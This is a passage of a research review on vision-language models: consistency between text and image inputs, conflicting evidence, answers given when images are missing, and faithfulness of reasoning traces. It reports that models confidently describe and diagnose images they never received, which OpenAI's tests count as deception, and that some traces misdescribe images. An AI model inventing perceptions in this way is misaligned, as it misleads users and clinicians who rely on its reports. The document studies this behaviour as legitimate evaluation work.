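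| GPT-5 accuracy | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 76.4% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% |

Its text and image answers agreed on 62.7% of questions. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, two unrelated solvers with accuracies $p$ and $q$ would agree at a rate of

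$$pq+\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{3}$$

For GPT-5's accuracies, chance agreement is 53% and the highest possible agreement is 83%. Its actual agreement was closer to chance than to the maximum, and part of the excess over chance may come from questions that are easy in both formats. Tang and colleagues used a similar baseline with equal accuracies and found that most of their 21 models were near it.

GPT-5 was almost always right when it had a graph as both image and text, so it could sometimes combine the two well. But this ability is far from general. In a partial rerun of IsoBench for *Compose and Fuse* (2025), giving models both versions brought little or no improvement over text alone, and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

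In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions as text, as pictures of the text and as a mixture of the two. To control for misreading, they counted only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly from the picture. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats 90.7% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 90.3%, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 only 14.9%. On newly generated equations, which could not have been in any model's training data, Gemma-3-12B was consistent on only 63.3%. So neither misreading nor memorised test questions can fully explain the inconsistency.

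Models may also reason less when a question is given as a picture. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 93.6% from text, with responses averaging 617 characters, but 30.7% from pictures, with responses averaging 32 characters. When it transcribed the picture and was then given its own transcription as text, it solved 94.8%. It could read and solve the problems, but did not work through them when it saw only the picture. GPT-5.2, by contrast, solved 95.8% from text and 96.5% from pictures.

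Reduced reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences, because Van Sprang and colleagues told their models to reason step by step in every format and still found different answers. The appearance of the text also matters. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, with handwriting doing the most harm, but Van Sprang and colleagues found almost no effect of font and some effect of colour. Van Sprang and colleagues used different fonts, and many of their questions included instructions to reason, which might have made the models less sensitive to appearance.

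Pictures of objects pose a different problem from pictures of text. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in multiple-choice questions with images of the things they named, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. All 42 models scored lower with the images, by 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash and up to 47.4 for the weakest model. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and other models lost 25.5. The loss was much smaller when the researchers used a picture of the written word instead, so most of the difficulty lay in recognising what the images of objects meant.

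Some of that loss may occur because the images don't perfectly convey the words they replace. Two people choosing the intended word from four options were right for 92% and 89% of the images, and each question contained 4.6 images on average. The gap also depends on how the researchers filtered the questions. When they used GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash for the main filtering steps, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the ranking of the nine models they rechecked did not change.

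Hua and colleagues then compared their results with those of *SEAM* for eight models that both had tested. Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the other, but the sizes of their text–image gaps on the two were uncorrelated. With only eight models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model has no single degree of modality alignment, and that its gap on chessboards, for example, would be a poor guide to its gap on scanned letters.

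### When image and text conflict

The benchmarks so far give the model an image or a text, or both when they agree. In practice the two may contradict each other, as when a report places a shadow in the left lung but the scan shows it in the right. *Words or Vision* (2025) describes a "blind faith in text," meaning that models tended to follow the text when it contradicted the image, especially if the text came first.

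Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, obtained a different result with documents. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that each model answered consistently from memory. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the remembered answer, either as text or as a picture of the same text. To compare how often a model adopted the passage's answer, they calculated

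$$G=100\times\frac{F_{\text{image}}-F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}}+F_{\text{text}}}$$

where $F$ is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage in all three attempts. A positive $G$ means that it followed the picture more often. On one of the two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +43 and GPT-5.4 +15, while most open models were close to zero. Because $G$ is a relative measure, +43 could mean 50% against 20%, or 5% against 2%.

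Lee and colleagues next gave the models a text passage and a picture of another passage that supported a different answer. On the same dataset, InternVL3-8B tended to follow whichever passage came last, scoring −93 (favouring the text) when the picture came first and +59 (favouring the picture) when the text came first. Eight of the 13 models switched their overall preference when the order changed. *Words or Vision* reported the opposite order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in either order, and the older LLaVA models favoured the text.

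If the image is blurred and the text is clear, a model should rely more on the text, so favouring one source is not always a fault. To separate such reasonable weighting from bias, *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) adds noise to the text and blur to the image independently and observes how the model's preference shifts. It attributes most of the apparent preference for text to stronger evidence in the text, with some additional bias that can increase or offset the effect. That account does not easily explain the order effect in Lee and colleagues' study, since swapping two passages leaves the evidence in each unchanged.

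Often the most useful response would be to point out the conflict. Two older models usually failed to do so in *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge where photographs were taken after someone has inserted misleading text. When asked whether the text and scene were consistent, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini recognised 13.9%.

### Whether closing the gap in representations improves behaviour

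Images and texts can occupy separate regions inside a model, and the evidence from CLIP and similar models is mixed on whether moving them together makes its answers more consistent. Liang and colleagues found that changing the size of the gap between these regions could improve classification. However, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites their experiments and those of a later study as evidence that narrowing the gap after training can make performance worse.

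Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, offer a reason why closing the gap may leave accuracy unchanged. Under certain conditions, the gap is a constant vector $g$ at right angles to the directions in which individual images and texts differ. CLIP matches an image to a caption by multiplying their vectors. If $x$ is an image vector without the gap and $y$ is a caption vector, then

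$$(x+g)\cdot y = x\cdot y + g\cdot y = x\cdot y$$

because the product of two vectors at right angles is zero. The gap therefore doesn't affect which caption fits best. In their experiments, moving one group of vectors towards the other did not reduce accuracy, but did make the output less likely to change when they disturbed the vectors slightly.

CLIP only matches images with texts, whereas a vision-language model processes both further before it answers. Van Sprang and colleagues found that, among the open models they tested, those with more similar vectors for matching images and words also gave more consistent answers. They leave open whether the similarity causes the consistency; better training could produce both.

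Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, tested cause and effect more directly, though with sound and images instead of text and images. In three open models that accept text, images and sound, they examined the internal vectors at the point where each model produces its answer. They identified one set of directions that carried the answer and another that predicted whether the answers from sound and image would differ. The predictive directions did not reflect a constant gap between the modalities, and subtracting the average difference between sound and image vectors barely changed the prediction.

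Cho and Park then shifted the vectors. Shifting them along the predictive directions or in random directions barely changed the answers. Shifting them along the answer directions for only one modality made matching answers diverge, while the same shift for both modalities mostly kept them in agreement. An internal difference can therefore predict inconsistent answers without causing them, so removing it may not make the answers more consistent. The experiment shows one way to create disagreement, but not how disagreement normally arises.

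Training models directly on equivalent inputs has worked better. Sun and colleagues took correct reasoning traces that Qwen3-VL-8B had written for text questions and trained the model to produce the same traces from pictures of those questions. Its accuracy on pictures of the mathematics problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, with no loss on text. This training changed the language model but not the image encoder. Training only the encoder raised accuracy to 85.3%, so better visual features also helped. Hua and colleagues reduced the gap of Qwen2-VL-7B to 16.7 points by training it on questions with images in place of words, compared with 26.8 points after training on the same questions as plain text.

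These gains are in accuracy. They would lower the ECE on images even for a model that still wrote "97%" under every answer.

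## Whether an answer depends on the image

A model can answer more questions about images correctly without relying on the images. The wording of a question may reveal the answer, or the model may have learned the usual answer to similar questions. Testing whether an answer depends on the image requires changing the image and checking how the output responds.

### Grounding as a counterfactual

An output is grounded in an image if it would have been different had the relevant part of the image been different. Reading a single answer or reasoning trace cannot settle this, because the claim is about a case that did not occur. An experimenter can create that case by removing the image, swapping it for another or editing a detail, and then asking the same question again. Ge, Li and Qiu ran this kind of test with grey images, and Felizzi and colleagues did so with blank ones.

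Models answer with some randomness, so one changed answer proves little. A better comparison uses the probabilities of all the possible answers:

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|P(a\mid x,q)-P(a\mid x',q)\big|$$

Here $P(a\mid x,q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ with image $x$, and $x'$ is the altered or missing image. If $D$ is 0, the change made no difference. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time with an X-ray and 60% of the time without it, $D$ is 0.3.

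Removing the image shows whether the model needs it, but the response then depends partly on how the model handles a question about a missing picture. Swapping the image for one with a different correct answer avoids this problem. Editing the image is even more precise. In the graph task, an experimenter could raise the capacity of an arrow that limits the flow, which changes the correct answer from 12 to 14. A model that still answers 12 has missed the new capacity. If the experimenter instead raises the capacity of an arrow that already has unused capacity, the answer should stay at 12.

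Grounding in this sense does not guarantee accuracy. A model that reads an 8 as 18 depends on the image and is wrong.

### Questions sent without their images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested the effect of removing images on a large scale. They wrote 200 open-ended questions that presuppose an image, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, covers subjects including chest X-rays, birds and newspapers. Most prompts contained only the question, but the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could be read as general knowledge questions, such as what phase the moon is in.

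In tests that supplied no image, the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered confidently as if they had seen one, on average more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342. Asked about a tissue slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each describing microscopic details of that tissue.

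Instructing models to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark tests commonly do, made things worse, raising the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' chat products noticed the missing image more often than the same models did through their APIs, but telling them that the message had one attachment removed this advantage.

The mirage count is a crude measure of the concept. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted as a mirage any that neither mentioned a missing image nor showed uncertainty. This rule would raise the rate by counting a bare "Spanish" in reply to a question about a newspaper, even though that answer describes nothing. It would also lower the rate by excluding a long invented description that contains one hedge.

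Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single diagnoses, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt encouraged an answer by stating that one image was attached and requesting a final diagnosis. Hospital software might send such a prompt after an image upload fails.

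### How much accuracy survives

The researchers then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

Mirage scores partly reflect luck, because the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them doesn't subtract what random guessing would achieve. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that got 70% of them right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%.

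Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. These are MMMU-Pro (university subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy).

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
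| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them. On the two biomedical benchmarks, its accuracy without images was less than half its accuracy with them. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that every model kept more than half its accuracy on every benchmark, though the figures may come from different runs. MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. After subtracting 20 percentage points from both accuracies, Gemini 3 Pro kept 31% of its accuracy when the images were removed, and GPT-5.1 kept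 52%.

Even so, scores of 38% to 49% without images are well above chance for an expert medical exam, so the text of the questions clearly helps a model answer them.

The clearest evidence of how well a model can do from text alone comes from one that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

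This seriously undermines the benchmark. The small model had learned patterns in ReXVQA's questions that the radiologists had no chance to study, so comparing the two doesn't show who reads X-rays better. The small model's result also doesn't show that the frontier models exploit these patterns, since they didn't have the same training.

### What accuracy without images implies

The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, so it does not measure how much the model uses an image when it has one. It therefore does not follow that the image contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of the models' performance, as The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a press report on the study, claims. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without images and 90 with them. Both have a mirage score of 78%, even if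 one examines the image every time and the other does so only when the text leaves the answer open.

Swapping the image would distinguish a model that uses it from one that relies on the text. For example, a question might mention a fall and ask whether the wrist is broken. The text suggests "yes", and so does the X-ray of a broken wrist, so both models answer "yes" with or without the image. If the X-ray is replaced with one of a healthy wrist, the model that uses the image should switch to "no", while the model that relies on the text may not.

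On a single question, a model may use the image and still give the same answer without it, because the text and the image may each be enough for that answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that systems whose outputs don't meaningfully shift without the image are "by definition" not grounding their reasoning in it. Their claim is reasonable for a system whose outputs stay the same across many varied questions. Elsewhere they are more careful, and say explicitly that they are not claiming models never use images.

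In the reported results, removing the images lowered the models' accuracy by 17 to 40 percentage points, which shows that some answers depended on the image. A 40-point drop means that at least 40% of the answers changed. The drop is therefore the minimum share of answers that depended on the image, and the true share could be much higher.

To fix leaky benchmarks, the researchers use a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of the 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

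Lucky guesses could account for many of the removed questions, even though three quarters were removed. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, even if the text contains no hints.

The remaining questions aren't a neutral sample either, because every model got them wrong without the images. With the images, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right, less than the 20% expected from random choice among five options. A model that kept its earlier answers after being given the images would get none right. GPT-5.1's low score may therefore mean that it often relied on the text more than the microscope images, but the remaining questions may also be harder or have misleading wording. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered benchmarks only to compare the models used in the filtering, which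 seems right.

### Guessing and playing along

Accuracy without an image also depends on whether the model is told that the image is missing. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. It did better when it wasn't told in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

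The question was the same in both conditions, so the notice changed how the model used it. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it treats the image as present, but not when it is told that it is guessing. Consistent with this, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks, perhaps because their questions were in its training data. But only one model was given the guessing test, and the notice also asked for a written reason. Any change to a prompt can shift accuracy, and the researchers describe their explanation of the mechanism as inferential.

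To find questions that give away their answers, benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without the image, but this method will miss some of them. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro answered half of the remaining questions without images.

The models may have answered without an image only because the prompts called for an answer. A question about "this photograph" presupposes a photograph, and most of the benchmark prompts stated that the model "MUST select exactly one answer". A student whose exam paper lacks a figure will also tick a box, which doesn't show that the student can't read figures.

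This is a good defence of the benchmark results but a poor one of the Phantom-0 results, where no rule forced an answer and the models could have replied that no image had arrived. For the user, a report on an X-ray that failed to upload is equally dangerous whether the model mistakenly treated the image as present or went along with the request.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI has run a similar test on four of its own reasoning models. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often a model answered as if the chart were there, which it counted as deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results for o3 and GPT-5, and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

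| Model | Condition | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Images removed | 87% |
| GPT-5 | Images removed | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Strict output rules | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Lenient output rules | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Strict output rules | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Lenient output rules | 54% |

GPT-5's rate was 9% on the CharXiv test, but on Phantom-0 it was among the models that produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests from which it had removed something essential, such as an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The CharXiv test is close to that training, while Phantom-0 tests whether the habit carries over to questions about a bird, a rash or a handwritten note.

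The two tests also differ in model settings and scoring. OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning, while Asadi and colleagues tested some versions of the GPT models with reasoning switched off. Their judge counted every response that showed no doubt, whereas OpenAI's judge classified responses as deceptive or not.

Formatting instructions also matter, at least for some models. Part of GPT-5.2's high rate came from prompts with rules such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model report a missing chart. OpenAI says the model prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. But GPT-5.2 still answered more than half the time when the rules were lenient. GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed whether the rules were strict or lenient.

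A missing-image rate therefore depends on the model, the questions and the prompt. It also doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on this test, even though OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses to ordinary users, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary use, so an average over all conversations is a poor measure of how models handle them.

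OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deceptive behaviour from a sample of such conversations in which the new model regenerates the last response. It also reports that, in a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking for it when information might be missing. The test did not cover missing images, but software that handles scans also needs to ask for missing information.

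### Images that do not contain the answer

Even when a model receives an image, the image may not contain what the user wants to know. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues collected 12,158 questions that were meant to be unanswerable from the 2,334 images they accompanied. The 28 models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, declined to answer 21.3% of the questions on average, with rates from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct.

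These rates are low partly by design. The researchers wanted hard cases, so they kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, and they then included those five models in the test. The rates therefore don't measure how often models decline unanswerable questions in general.

The average also mixes questions that have little in common. For a subset of 1,000 questions, Zhu and colleagues give the refusal rates of five open models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families by type:

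| Type of question | Example, for a picture of elephants near water | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | How they keep warm in the snowy tundra | 66.6% |
| Needs outside context | Why they are gathering there now | 30.4% |
| Vague | The colour of "the thing behind them" | 12.2% |
| Subjective or philosophical | Whether the photo evokes the connectedness of living beings | 3.5% |

Questions with a false premise are the best test of grounding, because the model has to detect that the picture contradicts the question. The models did fairly well on these. They almost never declined to answer the subjective questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, but it's doubtful that they should have declined. Someone who asks whether a photograph evokes a feeling may reasonably want an opinion.

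A high refusal rate does not prove grounding, because a model can learn to recognise questions that sound unanswerable without using the image. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of honest refusals, and its refusal rate rose from 29% to 99%, while its score for the quality of its reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. It kept nearly all of its accuracy on a separate benchmark of answerable questions, so it had not stopped answering everything. To test whether refusals depend on the image, a tester could pair each question with two images, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't, and check that the model declines only when the answer is missing.

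### Looking for grounding inside the model

Testing whether an answer depends on the image by removing or swapping the image requires extra runs. If a model's internal vectors showed whether an answer came from the image, one run would be enough. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

An answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the image, so the researchers ran each question with and without it. They labelled the response with the image a mirage if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if the model without the image said it couldn't see one. They left out unclear cases. They also had another model rephrase each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage and another to a genuine response. These pairs share an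 image and almost all of their meaning, so a difference in topic can't explain the different labels.

The researchers then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the label from the vectors inside the language model. On the main internal pathway, the probes trained on these pairs were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for chance. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses did 1 to 14 points worse in every comparison. The image encoder and the connector carried no detectable signal.

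Probes that used the difference between the vectors with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. But those probes compare the same two conditions that the researchers compared to assign the labels, so some of their success comes from how the labels were made. They also require the second run that an internal test was supposed to avoid.

The labels have the same problem as the broken wrist example. A model that reads the X-ray properly is still labeled "mirage" if it would have guessed the same diagnosis from the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational.

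They also propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and pays no attention to the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To see how much the text alone helps, they calculated

$$\mathrm{PHI}=\log p(a^{*}\mid Q)-\log p(a^{*}\mid Q_{\emptyset})$$

where $a^{*}$ is the correct answer, $Q$ is the question without its image, and $Q_{\emptyset}$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" A positive value means that the question's text makes the correct answer more probable. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Mirages on VQA-RAD thus can't easily come from helpful wording, and the probes generally found them easiest to detect there.

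The researchers call the proposal a hypothesis. If it is right, removing textual hints from benchmarks would address only the first kind of mirage. Testing the hypothesis would mean altering the supposed false image inside the model and checking whether the answer changes too.

Attention maps, a more familiar kind of internal evidence, show how strongly a model attends to each patch of the image. A bright spot over a dog suggests that the model looked at the dog before answering. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether more concentrated attention goes with correct answers in three small, older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate attention clusters and −0.012 with how widely attention was spread. Neither correlation differs significantly from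 zero. A classifier using eleven features of the maps correctly predicted whether an answer was right only 52% to 55% of the time, although a more elaborate classifier for a single architecture reached an AUROC of 0.725.

This is good evidence against trusting an answer because its heatmap looks neat. It is not evidence that the models ignored the image, since a model can attend to the right region and misinterpret it. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. This counterfactual test shows that some answers depended on the image. It would show that the heatmap picks out the patches that matter most only if hiding a random 30% of patches lowered accuracy less.

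Agreement across ten repeated answers predicted correctness much better than the maps did, with a correlation of 0.429. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. But a model that answers from the wording of the question can give the same answer every time, so agreement doesn't show that an answer depends on the image either.

The most direct check for a system in use is still to run the question again without the image and compare the responses. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study built such comparisons, rephrased questions, and checks between types of data into a system for reading heart scans. The individual models still produced mirages, but the system as a whole produced none, and its diagnoses were as accurate as before.

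## Whether written reasoning is faithful to the image and the answer

Removing or editing an image shows whether an answer depends on it, but not whether the reasoning trace accurately describes how the model reached that answer. In the graph task, a trace might state that the arrow from node 0 to node 1 has a capacity of 7, which is a claim about the image. If the trace then gives a sum followed by the answer 12, it also implies that the model used the sum to get the answer. Either claim can be false while the other is true, so a tester has to check both whether the trace matches the image and whether the answer came from the reasoning in the trace.

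### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing the faithfulness of an explanation with its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained shows that explanations of images can also be convincing but unfaithful, since it wrote convincing explanations of chest X-rays without processing any.

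Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

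The correctness of an answer is separate from the plausibility and faithfulness of its explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would reveal the mistake.

Studies of vision-language models often use "faithful" more loosely, for a trace that describes the image accurately. Suppose the graph has an arrow from node 0 straight to node 2 with capacity 5, one from node 0 to node 1 with capacity 7, and one from node 1 to node 2 with capacity 9. The largest flow is 5 + 7 = 12. In this looser sense, there are four possible outcomes:

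| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful perception | Reads 5, 7 and 9, and answers 12 | Reads 5, 7 and 9, but adds 5 and 9 and answers 14 |
| Unfaithful perception | Reads the 9 as an 8, which makes no difference to the flow, and answers 12 | Reads the 7 as a 1 and answers 6 |

The table covers only the link from the image to the trace. A model that copied 12 from the sample output in the prompt and then wrote sums to match it could produce the same text as a model in the top left cell. Accurate descriptions don't prove that a model used the image either, because it can guess what such images usually contain.

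### From the image to the trace

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured how often traces describe the image inaccurately. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first wrote its own description of the image. It then divided the trace into steps, labelled each as perception or reasoning, and marked the perception steps as faithful or unfaithful. "The cart is green" would be perception, and "so the answer is B" would be reasoning. The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

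$$\mathrm{UPR}=\frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

The researchers also tried to repair the traces without further training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for the first inaccurate description, and the original model then rewrote that step, with an instruction to ground it in the image. After at most three attempts, the model continued from the new text. They tested this on four open models, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results for one of them, ThinkLite-VL, were:

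| Benchmark | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

Before the repair, ThinkLite-VL had its lowest rate of inaccurate descriptions on MMVP, where it also had its lowest accuracy. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, but the rate also ignores omissions. It counts only false statements about the image, so a trace that accurately describes everything except the crucial detail gets a perfect score.

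Repairing the descriptions did not always improve the answers. On MMVP, OpenVLThinker's unfaithful perception rate fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%. Where accuracy rose, part of the gain may have come from Claude's feedback, since telling a small model that its description is wrong gives it information about the image. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps on MMVP, its unfaithful perception rate fell only to 6.5%, and its accuracy dropped to 33.3%. Even with Claude's help, 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged steps failed after three attempts.

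*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tests for omissions. It contains 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs, made by recolouring, removing or moving objects, and people verified the edits. In the harder part, each pair has two to five differences. The table compares how often models detected any difference with how well they identified the changed objects and how well their traces matched the visual evidence. Precision is the share of reported objects that had changed, and recall is the share of changed objects that the model reported.

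| Model | Noticed a difference | Precision | Recall | Faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5% | 88.9% | 57.2% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1% | 81.2% | 48.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 74.3% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 88.2% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8% | 50.1% | 31.0% | 29.5% |

Lv and colleagues describe the gap between GLM-4.5V's 92.5% and 58.3% as "Seeing but Lying", but much of it probably comes from changes that the model overlooked. A model that notices one change out of four passes the detection test, even though its trace leaves out the other three. GLM-4.5V was right about most of the objects it reported but missed over 40% of the changed ones. In every row of the table, the faithful-reasoning score is much closer to recall than to precision.

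In the benchmark, models also answer separately whether two pictures are the same and whether they are different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's contradictions fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, but this need not mean that it saw the differences better, because a model that misses a small change and judges the pictures to be the same both times is also consistent.

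To explain the errors, Lv and colleagues compared attention maps with what the models wrote. In some cases the model attended little to the changed region. In others it attended to the right place but described it wrongly. They interpret this as a made-up justification overriding the visual evidence, but the model may instead have misread the object. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses blank, noisy and conflicting images to locate the failure. Its scores distinguish three cases: the model doesn't detect the image, detects it but doesn't use it, or shifts its answer probabilities with the image without changing its final answer.

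### When the judge has the same blind spot

A model that judges reasoning traces may miss the same details in an image as the model that wrote them. If both read an 8 as an 18, the judge will accept the error as accurate.

Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 300 traces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge reached 0.93 for the number of perception steps in each trace and 0.69 for the number of unfaithful ones. The researchers consider anything above 0.6 acceptable, but agreement on the number of unfaithful steps was only 0.56 for the science questions. The annotators were also the study's authors. The comparison used counts, so a judge and a person who each found one error in a trace would agree even if they blamed different sentences.

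Some evidence suggests that the repair does more than produce text that Claude rates well. ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP, as judged by Claude 4, still fell from 8.4% to 2.1% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude 3.7 as the error detector. However, the human annotators checked only unrepaired traces, so a rewritten sentence that misled both models would count as a success.

Judges also seem less reliable on harder steps. In *Med-StepBench* (2026), vision-language models generally became worse at detecting errors as clinical reasoning moved from its first step to its fourth.

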